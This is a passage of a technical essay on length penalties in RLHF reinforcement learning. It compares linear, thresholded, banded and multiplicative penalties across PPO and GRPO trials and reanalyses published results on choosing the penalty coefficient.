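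Reward scaling can also shorten answers without a length penalty. When Singhal and colleagues normalized their reward scores, average length fell from 230 tokens to 128 on WebGPT, from 257 to 249 on Stack and from 94 to 82 on RLCD. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), by contrast, found similar training trajectories with and without reward scaling. A trial that introduces scaling and a length penalty together cannot show that the penalty shortened the answers.

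Some programs whiten the rewards of all tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes whitening as giving the values zero mean and unit variance, and notes that implementations differ widely. If the program subtracts the average token reward, it removes a linear charge completely, because charging α on each token lowers every reward and the average by α. A single charge of αT at the end is also cancelled in total, because the average still falls by α and the subtraction adds α back to each of the T tokens.

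The version that Huang and colleagues describe adds the average back after the division, so the charge survives. It also creates a charge of its own. Take 30-token answers that each score 4.5, and ignore the KL terms. The average token reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.81, so whitening turns each zero reward into

(0 − 0.15)/0.81 + 0.15 ≈ −0.036

Reward whitening gives every token before the last a small, unintended penalty. This may partly explain why it produced shorter summaries in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts.

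Advantage whitening happens after GAE and does less harm. It divides the effects of the score and the charge by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

### Clipping and averaging

Reward clipping limits the score to a range from −c to c. *ODIN* clips the reward model's score first, then subtracts the KL term and the length penalty. Suppose c = 2, the penalty is α = 0.005 per token, and two answers of 100 and 200 tokens both score 3.5. Ignoring the KL term, their rewards are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting the penalty before clipping would give 3.0 and 2.5, which both clip to 2, so the shorter answer would have no advantage. The drawback of clipping first is that once a score exceeds c, extra tokens can't raise the clipped score, however useful they are, but each one still lowers the reward by α.

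A program that applies the charge and then replaces the reward of an unfinished answer with a fixed penalty can likewise erase it.

The way PPO averages the loss affects how strongly the length penalty acts on answers of different lengths. If PPO averages within each answer and then across answers, a token in a 400-token answer has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer, which weakens the penalty most in the longest answers. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch gives each token equal weight.

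The *Length Value Model* paper shows that averaging within answers also changes what the value function learns, because long continuations count for less. Suppose an answer is equally likely to end up 100 or 300 tokens long. The correct expectation is 200 tokens, but weighting each case by one over its length gives 150. With α = 0.005, the value function would underestimate the expected charge by 0.25.

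### Answers that shrink without a charge

A badly initialized value function can shorten answers by itself. Developers often initialize it from the reward model, since both output a number for a piece of text. But the reward model was trained to score only finished answers. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs before the end token were almost always negative. In one example, the output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end token.

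Yuan and colleagues traced a collapse in answer length to this mismatch. If the value estimates rise as an answer nears completion, the differences δ_t are positive even when the tokens are no better than usual. Earlier tokens have more of these differences ahead of them, so their advantages are biased upward the most, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

Their PPO runs used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rule-based reward of +1 or −1 for mathematics answers, a KL coefficient of zero and no length penalty. With ordinary PPO, answers became shorter soon after training began, and the model solved 5.6% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They then trained the value function on answers from a fixed policy before starting PPO, with λ = 1 so that its targets were the rewards earned. This stopped the collapse in length and, combined with a separate λ for the value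 function, raised the AIME score to 41.9%.

The bias probably matters less for short summaries than for long chains of reasoning. Still, a developer who adds a length penalty and sees answers shrink at once should repeat the run with α = 0 before attributing the change to the coefficient. A plot of average advantage against token position would also reveal the bias. A developer who trains the value function before PPO should include the charge in the training rewards. Otherwise, with α = 0.005 and answers of 200 tokens, the value function would start PPO overestimating the return by a full point.

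## Trials of a linear charge and the choice of its coefficient

Most of the evidence on linear length penalties used with a reward model learned from preferences comes from two PPO trials: Singhal and colleagues' runs with a length penalty, and *ODIN*'s sweep of constant penalty coefficients.

### One working run out of three

Singhal and colleagues penalized each token by σ/N, where σ is again the moving standard deviation of reward. They set N close to the average length of the SFT model's answers: 100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD. As in their standard runs, training usually lasted 150 to 200 updates.

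Only the RLCD run worked. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training. The paper calls this convergence failure and omits both runs from its results, so it gives no answer lengths or win rates for them. Other values of N produced similar patterns, and stricter versions of the constraint generally made convergence worse.

| RLCD | Average tokens | Reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
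|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 59 | 4.40 | 37% |
| PPO with the linear charge | 72 | 5.20 | 44% |
| PPO with reward scaling, no charge | 82 | 5.00 | 41% |
| Standard PPO | 94 | 5.50 | 50% |

The penalized run kept 73% of standard PPO's reward gain while adding 37% as many tokens. It also beat reward scaling on both reward and win rate, with shorter answers. Its 44% win rate against standard PPO is significantly below 50%, but the judges were language models and its answers were 23% shorter, so length bias may explain some of the deficit.

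Reward also appears to flatten as answers get longer. The penalized policy's answers were 13 tokens longer than the SFT model's and scored 0.80 points higher, or about 0.06 per token. Standard PPO added another 22 tokens but only 0.30 points, or about 0.014 per token. The comparison is rough because it combines separate runs and attributes all of the improvement to length. Still, a linear penalty can stop answers at a moderate length only if reward flattens in this way.

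The length penalty did not make PPO much better at raising the reward by means other than length. When Singhal and colleagues repeated their equal-length comparison on the interventions, length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain as before. The penalized policy seems to have changed in much the same way as the unpenalized one, but by less.

Anyone reproducing the trial should use the formula in the 2024 version of the paper. In the 2023 version, Singhal and colleagues left out the reward model's score R, so the printed formula would reward only brevity. The omission was presumably a misprint, since the RLCD answers grew longer and scored higher.

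### A test of the break-even coefficient

If the break-even idea is right, the charge should have exceeded the reward for an extra token on WebGPT and Stack but not on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their published numbers allow a rough version of it.

The simplest estimate of the reward for an extra token divides standard PPO's total reward gain by the number of tokens it added. The earlier section's estimate first subtracts the gain at equal length. It also uses slightly different totals from another part of the paper, which makes it higher on WebGPT.

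| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward gain per added token | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Gain that came with length, per added token | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Charge per token | 0.01σ | 0.005σ | 0.02σ |
| σ at which the charge breaks even | 0.5–0.6 | 1.5–2.6 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Did the reward rise? | No | No | Yes |

The paper does not report σ, so the test can only show which values would fit the results. Any σ between about 0.6 and 1.0 puts the charge above break-even on WebGPT, where training failed, and below it on RLCD, where training worked. Stack is harder to explain because its charge was the smallest multiple of σ, and σ would have to exceed 1.5 for the charge to pass even the lower break-even estimate. Standard PPO raised the average Stack reward by 0.69, which would then be less than half a standard deviation. This is possible, since each reward model has its own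 scale, but the paper gives no evidence that σ was that large.

A second check uses the correlation ρ between reward and length and doesn't require the value of σ. The regression slope is ρσ/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of answer length, so a charge of σ/N exceeds the slope only if τ is greater than ρN. This threshold is 72 tokens on WebGPT, 110 on Stack and about 34 on RLCD. Answers on Stack averaged 203 tokens with a limit of 256, so their standard deviation was at most 104 and the charge did not exceed the slope. Training worked on RLCD even though its threshold is the easiest to pass.

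This check assumes that rewards vary as much among answers to one prompt as they do across a training batch. Batches mix prompts, so the real σ was probably larger and all three charges harsher than the check implies. Even so, the two checks give different answers about which setting had the harshest charge relative to its slope. I would treat the break-even coefficient as a way to find the right order of magnitude, not as a rule that these runs confirm.

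A flat reward does not prove that the charge was too high, either. On WebGPT, only 2% of standard PPO's reward gain remained at equal length, so a charge that exactly canceled the incentive to write more would have left PPO with almost nothing to gain, and the reward would have looked flat. In the first version of their paper, Singhal and colleagues similarly conclude that length is hard to separate from reward after the reward model has been trained.

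That explanation does not work for Stack, where more than half of the gain remained at equal length. PPO itself may be part of the problem. Stack's answers were the longest, which weakens the effect of an end-of-answer penalty on early tokens. The average SFT score on Stack was also near zero, so many rewards were probably negative, and Fatemi and colleagues saw PPO lengthen answers when rewards were negative. No one has tested either explanation on these runs. Stack also failed when Singhal and colleagues dropped long answers from training, so that setting may have been fragile.

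### Sweeping a constant coefficient

Because the slope of reward against length shifts during training, *ODIN* drops σ and finds a constant α by trial and error. The PPO runs used α = 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. For ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the value function with the reward of the policy's greedy answer, the grid ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001.

All runs started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens on the test prompts. The reward model was trained on about 22,000 OpenAssistant comparisons. PPO then ran for 702 updates on about 7,500 prompts, with answers limited to 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues varied other settings too, including the learning rate, the KL coefficient and PPO's clipping range, and usually evaluated three checkpoints from each run.

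These charges were probably much smaller than those of Singhal and colleagues. Their WebGPT charge of 0.01σ would fall within *ODIN*'s grid only if σ were at most 0.1, but PPO raised the average WebGPT reward by 0.70. The reward models differ, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap may help explain why Singhal and colleagues had convergence failures and *ODIN* reports none for its length penalty.

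With GPT-4 as the judge, the charge raised the score-length frontier for both PPO and ReMax. This is the strongest evidence that a linear charge can do more than shorten answers. It has some weaknesses, though:

- Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the charge because of limited computing power, so they compared only runs that shared the same other settings. Within that matched set, the penalized group tended to have more runs, because each combination of settings could appear with several values of α. Those extra tries may account for some of the improvement.
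- The PPO comparison in the *ODIN* conference paper covers answers of about 185 to 220 tokens, nearly all shorter than Vicuna's own average. The paper itself warns that averages below 210 may indicate poor quality.
- The plot groups all values of α together. It shows that some charge in the grid helped, but not which one, so it offers no recommended coefficient.

### Comparison with a reward model that ignores length

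*ODIN* mainly proposes removing length from the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model has two outputs that share all the layers below them. Their sum is trained to predict people's preferences, as in ordinary reward model training. Extra loss terms push one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and a further term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length output and use only the other as the reward.

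The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. With either algorithm, policies trained on this reward had a higher frontier than those trained with the ordinary reward model and a linear length penalty.

Chen and colleagues also compared the best policies directly. In their conference paper, they matched the policies at average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax, and at 230 and 240 for PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, to offset its position bias. Eight college students rated answers to a sample of 60 prompts for each group, with at least three ratings per sample. They could choose either answer or call the two similar, and their instructions listed brevity among the criteria.

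The students preferred the two-output reward model's policies in every comparison. The margin was largest at 260 tokens, which only the ReMax comparison covers. With 60 prompts and ties on 30% of them, the standard error of wins minus losses is about 11 percentage points, so a small margin in any single comparison could easily be due to chance. The consistent direction across comparisons is stronger evidence than the individual results.

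This study shows that the linear penalty was worse than another remedy. It does not show whether people prefer penalized PPO to ordinary PPO at the same length, because the students never compared the two. The only evidence that penalized PPO is better at the same length comes from GPT-4.

*ODIN* attributes the linear penalty's disadvantage partly to its shape, since subtracting a multiple of length can remove only a linear relationship. Suppose that length contributes ln|y| to the reward. A penalty of about 0.0059 per token gives 50-token and 400-token answers the same net reward for length, but an answer of about 168 tokens still gets half a point more than either, regardless of content. The two-output model also reduced two measures of rank correlation between reward and length from 0.34 and 0.42 to below 0.01. These measures detect curved relationships as long as they consistently rise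 or fall.

### Failed optimization and collapse to short answers

A run with a length penalty can go wrong in two ways. The optimization can fail, so that the reward does not rise and the policy learns little. The policy can also collapse to short answers, in which case the penalized reward rises while quality falls, because being brief increases that reward more than being useful does.

In the PPO trials, optimization failed on WebGPT and Stack, but no collapse in length was documented. The one successful run by Singhal and colleagues still gave longer answers than the SFT model, and they do not report the lengths of the failed runs. *ODIN*'s shortest PPO answers in the penalty comparison were only about 16% shorter than Vicuna's.

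The evidence for over-shortening comes mostly from other kinds of training. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained agents to judge code, with feedback that a program could verify. Under a continuous penalty on long responses, the median length fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. The average reward peaked at 0.777 at the middle length and declined to 0.755 at the shortest, so the responses had clearly become too short, though the loss was small. The agents also took fewer steps to check their work.

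Li and colleagues found that, in group-relative training, their strongest penalty made answers much shorter and left only limited gains over the base model. As they weakened it, performance improved and then leveled off while answers kept getting longer. Their coefficient scales a penalty computed relative to other answers, so its value can't guide the choice of a per-token α. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty encourages short, incorrect answers to reasoning problems, and it uses a reward designed to prevent this.

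Collapse remains a risk for PPO because a high enough α makes very short answers optimal. Developers need to record the reward model's score separately from the length penalty to tell the two failures apart.

| | Reward model's score | Score minus charge | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful charge | Rises | Rises | Grows less than without a charge |
| Failed optimization | Stays flat | Stays flat | May move either way |
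| Collapse to short answers | Falls | Rises | Keeps falling |

These patterns are typical but are not strict tests. A reward model that is biased toward long answers will give shorter answers lower scores even when they are just as good. A falling score is therefore a reason to read the answers before concluding that they have become worse.

### A procedure for choosing α

The trials do not justify a universal coefficient, but they do support a way of searching for one.

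A developer can begin by measuring the slope of reward against length. This requires several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, sampled from the current policy. Eight per prompt would match the correlation measurements of Singhal and colleagues. The slope is then

s = Σ (R − R̄)(L − L̄) / Σ (L − L̄)²

where R is an answer's reward, L is its length, and R̄ and L̄ are the averages for its own prompt. The sums run over all answers to all prompts. Subtracting each prompt's averages prevents the estimate from treating a difference between prompts as a reward for length.

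For example, suppose four answers to one prompt have lengths of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, and rewards of 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55. The numerator is 14 and the denominator is 2,000, so the slope is 0.007 per token. The rewards should be on the same scale as those from which the program will subtract the charge. It is safest to leave out answers that reached the token limit, because their natural length is unknown.

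The measurement is worth repeating on a checkpoint from an unpenalized PPO run. If the slope has changed from 0.007 to 0.003, a single break-even estimate would be misleading, and the sweep should cover both values. A linear charge also requires the slope to flatten as length grows, and a plot of average reward by length would show whether it does.

The next step is to try values of α on a logarithmic scale, because the uncertainty covers more than a factor of ten and equal steps would waste runs. Most of the values should be below s, because s includes some reward for useful content and the reported failures probably came from relatively large charges. With s = 0.006, a reasonable first set is 0, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.002 and 0.006. If the best result is at either end of the range, the sweep should continue in that direction.

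Five runs are practical at the scale of these trials. A PPO run took about 32 GPU-hours for Singhal and colleagues and about 88 for Chen and colleagues, so five would take roughly 160 or 440. The other settings, especially β and reward normalization, should stay fixed during this first sweep, because changing them could also affect length.

When rewards depend on correctness, the reward for a correct answer sets a simple upper limit on the total charge. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained with GRPO and gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They subtracted 0.1 × L/4,096 from the reward for an answer of L tokens, or about 0.000024 per token, and advised keeping the coefficient small so that it would not disturb the main reward too much. The longest allowed answer lost 0.1, so a correct answer always earned at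 least 0.8 more than a wrong one with the same format. On MATH500, the charge shortened the answers of three small models by 28% to 43% compared with GRPO alone, and accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points.

That guarantee does not hold for a preference reward model, because there is no fixed gap between its scores for good and bad answers. The coefficient of 0.000024 should therefore not be reused in PPO with a learned reward.

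Finally, the runs should be compared at equal length, because differences in length make differences in score hard to interpret. *How2Everything* (2026) used GRPO to train models to write step-by-step instructions. Qwen3-8B trained without a length reward scored 67.0 on the paper's benchmark with answers of 149 tokens, compared with 48.6 when trained with one, which shortened its answers to 97 tokens, almost exactly the length of the reference answers. The 18-point gap might reflect lost content, a judge's preference for longer answers, or both.

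Comparing score-length frontiers avoids this problem. It requires several checkpoints for each α and a similar number of unpenalized runs, perhaps with different learning rates. People can then compare the best policies at two or three matched lengths. Reducing the standard error in the earlier example from 11 points to 4 would take about 430 prompts.

Even at matched average lengths, answers to simple prompts may contain padding. In an example from *ODIN*, the prompt asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The PPO policy with a length penalty correctly said the equation was false, but then repeated the point, said it was glad to have helped and invited more questions, using 69 tokens. The policy trained on the two-output reward model answered in 18 tokens.

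## Charging only answers that run over a limit

A linear penalty also shortens answers that were never too long, because cutting ten useful tokens from a 40-token answer reduces the penalty as much as cutting ten repetitive ones from a 400-token answer. An overlong-only penalty is zero until an answer passes a limit N, so a developer who objects only to rambling answers can discourage them without penalizing shorter ones.

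### Steps and ramps

The simplest version subtracts a constant c from every answer that is too long:

R(x, y) − c if |y| > N, and R(x, y) otherwise

With N = 200 and c = 0.5, every answer longer than 200 tokens receives the same penalty of 0.5, however long it is. If the reward model adds 0.006 for each extra token, as estimated for WebGPT, an answer at least 84 tokens over the limit scores higher than one that stops at 200. A constant penalty therefore needs either a large c or a cap on generation not far above N.

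A ramp makes the penalty grow with the excess. The best-known one comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training recipe for mathematical reasoning that modifies GRPO and has no KL term. With N as the start of the ramp and M as its end, it adds this term to the reward:

- 0 if |y| ≤ N
- −(|y| − N)/(M − N) if N < |y| ≤ M
- −1 if |y| > M

They set N to 16,384 tokens and M to 20,480, and stopped generation at M. A rule-based reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scored 0.5 after the length penalty. A correct answer that used all 20,480 tokens scored 0, still one point more than a short wrong answer.

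Inside the ramp, each token lowers the reward by 1/(M − N), which acts as α. In *DAPO* this is 0.00024, about 1/25 of the estimated reward per token on WebGPT. A ramp that shallow would hardly limit the length of a chat model's answers if its reward model favored length as strongly as that.

The next table compares a linear penalty (α = 0.004) with one that ramps up from 200 to 300 tokens, using three invented answers to one prompt.

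| Length | Reward model's score | Score after linear charge | Score after ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 190 tokens | 1.4 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 280 tokens | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.9 |

The three answers score almost the same under the linear charge, but the 190-token answer scores clearly highest under the ramp. If its extra 90 tokens explain something the shortest answer left out, the ramp gives the better result, because the linear charge cancels nine tenths of the reward for writing them. If they are padding, the policy still gets the full reward for them under the ramp.

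The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result in general. Two answers shorter than N incur no penalty, so their relative probabilities are the same as in unpenalized training. With a reward slope of 0.006 per token and β = 0.04, 50 extra tokens below the limit still multiply an answer's weight by exp(7.5), or about 1,800. Answers should gather near the limit unless the reward flattens first. The coefficient matters less than it does in a linear penalty, because any ramp much steeper than the reward's slope will stop the growth in length, and the final length now depends largely on N.

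### Truncated and omitted answers

Truncation stops generation at N and gives an unfinished answer a reward of zero. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) fits this and other length rewards into one formula:

C(y) + λ(y) · S(y)

C(y) is normally the reward for correctness, S(y) is the length-based term, and λ(y) is its weight. For truncation, C(y) is zero because the length-based term includes the reward for correctness and gives it only to answers within the limit. An overlong answer therefore loses all the reward it would have earned, whereas a ramp subtracts a set amount.

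Zero is a poor reward for truncated answers when the reward model was trained on preferences, because its zero point is arbitrary. The average SFT answer on WebGPT scored −0.45, so a truncated answer given zero would have scored higher than the average complete one.

A missing-end-token penalty has the same problem. It gives a fixed low score to any answer that reaches the token limit without producing the end token, which makes sense because the reward model was trained on finished answers. But a score of −1 is about half a point below the average SFT answer's score on WebGPT and 5.4 points below it on RLCD, where the average was 4.4. The penalty should therefore depend on the scores in the current batch.

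It is also possible to penalize the advantage directly, as Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, did in two of their five training runs. If the model reached the token cap before finishing a turn, they replaced the turn's advantage A with

min(A, 0) − 0.1

An advantage of 0.4 becomes −0.1, and one of −0.3 becomes −0.4. Training therefore makes every unfinished turn less likely, regardless of where the reward's zero point is. The training used CISPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares answers within a group. In these two runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the results against written criteria, so neither used a reward model learned from preferences.

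Developers can also leave overlong answers out of the update. *DAPO* does this with overlong filtering, which keeps truncated answers in the batch but excludes their tokens from the loss. The argument for it is that sound reasoning may run out of room, so punishing every truncated answer adds noise. With filtering, training neither encourages nor discourages these answers.

### The evidence from PPO

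The only evidence on threshold penalties in PPO with a learned preference reward is a footnote by Singhal and colleagues. They tried several variants of their linear penalty, including a scalar penalty past a length threshold, and saw similar convergence failures. They don't report the threshold, penalty size or answer lengths for these runs. The result is still a reason not to assume that the linear penalty failed only because it also penalized short answers.

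To omit long answers, they replaced any answer that exceeded a limit with another drawn at random from the batch. The limits were 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD, each 24 tokens above the value of N in their linear penalty. They chose this margin to keep training stable, but the reward rose only on WebGPT.

| WebGPT | Average tokens | Reward | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
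| SFT model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| PPO, long answers omitted | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |
| PPO with reward scaling | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |

The 48% win rate is not significantly below 50%, which is a good result given that the judges prefer longer answers and these were little more than half as long as standard PPO's. But reward scaling, which has no rule about length, gave answers of the same length with a slightly higher reward, so the results in the table are no reason to prefer omission.

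The average of 127 tokens is also slightly above the limit of 124. Omission evidently did not keep answers under the limit, which makes sense because no update discouraged answers for being too long.

Omitting answers over the limit worked only on WebGPT, whereas the linear penalty had worked only on RLCD. On Stack, the SFT model's average of 203 tokens was close to the limit, so the program probably replaced a large share of each batch with duplicates, leaving fewer distinct answers to train on. The same thing may have happened on RLCD, where the limit was even closer, only 15 tokens above the SFT average. Each result appears to come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

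### A band around a reference length

If the training data includes a reference answer for each prompt, its length can set the limit. *How2Everything* did this when training models with GRPO to write step-by-step instructions. Let r be the answer's length divided by the reference's length. The length reward is

- 1 if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2
- exp(−5(|r − 1| − 0.2)/0.8) otherwise

For a reference of 97 tokens, the average in this dataset, answers of about 78 to 117 tokens receive the full reward. An answer 1.53 times as long as the reference receives 0.13, and an answer half as long receives 0.15. Unlike a ramp, the band also penalizes answers that are too short.

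The main reward came from an 8-billion-parameter judge model fine-tuned on about 73,000 verdicts by GPT-5. It gave 1 if it found no critical failure in the steps and 0 otherwise. Running 53% over the reference length therefore lowered the reward almost as much as a critical failure did. A third reward depended on whether the steps had the right format.

| | Score before training | Trained with band | Trained without band |
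|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (97 tokens) | 67.0 (149 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (98 tokens) | 54.4 (130 tokens) |

The scores are the percentage of answers in which the judge found no critical failure. This measure favors longer answers, and a regression in *How2Everything* gives a rough idea of how much. Among answers from seven models, after controlling for topic, number of steps and listed resources, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015.

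The unrestricted Qwen3-8B wrote answers 53 percentage points longer, relative to the reference, than the version trained with the band. Since 1.015⁵³ is about 2.2, the regression predicts that its odds of passing would be 2.2 times as high. The version trained with the band scored 48.6%, so the predicted score is 67.6%, and the actual score was 67.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation predicts 55.7%, and the actual score was 54.4%. The usual relationship between score and length is therefore large enough to account for the entire gap in both models.

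That does not prove the extra words were worthless. The judge counts missing temperatures, times and quantities as critical failures, and a longer step has more room for these details. The regression cannot separate such details from padding, and this calculation applies it to answers longer than most of those it was fitted to. But in early experiments, wordier versions of the instructions could raise the score even when the content stayed the same. The prompt also asked for one concise sentence per step, so answers 50% longer than the reference probably followed it less closely.

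The version trained with the band still gained 10 points over the original Qwen3-8B. The gain was 8.8 points when GPT-5 judged the same answers and 8.0 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Training could therefore improve the instructions while keeping their length close to the reference. No comparable check exists for the unrestricted run, and no human evaluation compared the two versions.

A length band is harder to use with ordinary preference data, where a prompt rarely has one right length. The preferred answer in each pair could set the band, but preferred answers are more often the longer ones, so the band would keep some of the length bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used GRPO to train models to imitate particular people in conversation, with a language model as the judge. The person's real reply gave them a more natural target, and they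 penalized replies outside a band around its length.

### Limits in mathematical reasoning

Much of the evidence for limits comes from training on mathematics with rule-based rewards. In *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B solved 30% of problems from the 2024 AIME after ordinary GRPO and 36% once overlong filtering was added. A change to clipping then raised this to 38%, and the ramped length penalty raised it to 41%. The paper adds its techniques in sequence, so each gain may depend on those before it. The limits were also meant to stabilize training, and answers could still grow below them.

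Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used truncation in *DLER* to shorten answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, answers became shorter but accuracy kept falling. With a modified recipe, the average answer across five benchmarks shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose on all five, by 0.2 to 4.1 points.

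In one of their changes, Liu and colleagues discarded prompts whose answers all earned the same reward and sampled new ones, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Early in training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 earned full reward on about 40% of prompts. While these prompts were kept, training depended too heavily on questions the model could already answer briefly, and the average length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the allowance. With the change, answers first shortened and then grew again to use the available tokens.

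Liu and colleagues also tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same recipe. All of them gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and length, and they differed mainly in where the result fell along that trade-off. Truncation also needed the least compute to train with, because generation stopped at the limit. These results are good evidence for using simple limits when a program can check the answer, but weaker evidence for using them in preference training. There, the reward itself may increase with every added sentence, so answers that grow back to the limit could be padded.

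### One limit for easy and hard prompts

A limit high enough for difficult requests hardly affects answers to easy ones. If the limit N is 300 tokens, a 290-token answer to a one-line question receives no penalty. Once every answer in a batch is below N, the penalty has no effect on the update.

One response is to lower the limit during training. The overview in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* says ThinkPrune chooses a new limit for each of three training stages. Another is to set the limit by difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained their 7B model for another 150 steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens for questions it usually solved and 4,000 for the rest. The average answer length fell from 2,405 tokens to 2,167. Accuracy changed by less than a point on four benchmarks and dropped by 1.7 points on the AIME. This approach requires a measure of whether the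 model has solved a question, which a preference score does not provide. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead compares lengths within each group of answers, to avoid penalizing longer answers to complex prompts that need more words.

The limits in some recent training runs are far too high to control the length of an ordinary chat answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used GRPO with a learned reward model and a cap of 12,000 tokens in its RLHF stage, without overlong filtering, so truncated answers still counted in the update. This stage made answers less verbose and repetitive. The cap may have helped, but there is no matching run without the cap, and the model had already been fine-tuned on very long reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) raised the cap to 16,000 tokens and again did not filter overlong answers.

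In their run on requests with many constraints, Mehta and Chen penalized a long answer only if its reward was at or below its group's average. GPT-6.1 Sol again scored the answers against written criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and reached 0.25 at 49,152, which was also the later cap on generation. If the group's average is 0.6, a 49,152-token answer that scored 0.8 keeps its full reward, while one that scored 0.5 drops to 0.25. A long answer to a hard prompt can therefore still earn full reward if it scores above the group's average.

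The trained model improved by 4.5 to 8.3 points on all four instruction-following benchmarks, but Mehta and Chen report no matching run without the length penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. In all five runs, two of which had no length penalty of any kind, the trained models used 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens as the original model on every benchmark with token records.

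## Multiplying the reward by a length factor

A linear charge and a ramp both subtract an amount that depends only on length. Cutting 100 tokens past the limit saves the same amount whether the answer was excellent or useless, so a policy that can't find a good answer can still raise its reward by writing a short one. A multiplicative penalty ties the saving to quality. It replaces the reward R with

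R · S

where S is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the answer grows. Shortening an answer gains R times the increase in S, which is very little when R is close to zero.

Li and colleagues call their version Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It works with GRPO and uses the factor

S = 1/(1 + κL/L̄)

where L is the answer's length, L̄ is the average length of the sampled answers to the same prompt, and κ is the strength of the penalty. (They write α for κ, but α here always means a charge per token.) With κ = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86% and one twice as long keeps 60%. Halving an average answer therefore pays if the shorter version keeps at least 88% of the original reward. Under a linear charge, the same cut pays if the loss is smaller than a fixed amount, and for a poor answer that amount may exceed everything it had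 earned.

Other recent training recipes multiply the reward for similar reasons. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models with GRPO, uses a logarithmic factor so that shortening a response helps only if the useful reasoning survives. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes rewards for transcribing document pages, uses only a multiplying factor for outputs that are too short, because subtracting a penalty can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page.

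### Two propositions about the length signal

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues worked out how length enters that calculation in each case. Write the additive version as R + wS, where w is the weight on brevity. Subtracting the mean gives

(R − μ_R) + w(S − μ_S)

where μ_R and μ_S are the group's averages. The length term has the weight w for every answer, however good or bad.

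For the product, split S into its average and its deviation from that average, so that RS = μ_S·R + R(S − μ_S). The mean of RS is μ_R·μ_S + Cov(R, S), and subtracting it leaves

μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S) − Cov(R, S)

The deviation in length is now weighted by the answer's own reward. The covariance is the same for every answer in the group, so it cannot change their order.

Suppose two answers to a prompt have 100 and 300 tokens. With κ = 0.33, S is 0.86 for the shorter and 0.67 for the longer. The table compares a pair of good answers with a pair of poor ones, using w = 1.

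| | R, short / long | R + S, short / long | R · S, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | 0.80 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 1.57 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| Poor pair | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.04 / 0.10 |

The longer answer is better by 0.10 in both pairs. Adding S puts the shorter answer ahead in both, while multiplying by S does so only in the good pair. With multiplication, the longer answer's quality term is +0.038 in both pairs, but its length term is −0.014 in the poor pair and −0.085 in the good pair.

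Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this argument. If both answers score 0.05, their products are 0.043 and 0.033, and normalization turns that small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if both had scored 0.90. Training on equally poor answers therefore still pushes the policy toward brevity, unless their rewards are exactly zero. PPO does not normalize within each prompt, so the incentive to shorten answers would shrink as R falls. But PPO often samples only one answer per prompt, so a developer would need another source for L̄, such as a running average.

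### When the reward is negative

The propositions assume that R lies between 0 and 1. A reward model's scores are not limited to that range, and multiplying a negative score by a smaller factor raises it. If both answers in the example scored −0.45, the SFT model's average on WebGPT, the 100-token answer would get −0.39 and the 300-token answer −0.30, so the penalty would favor the longer one.

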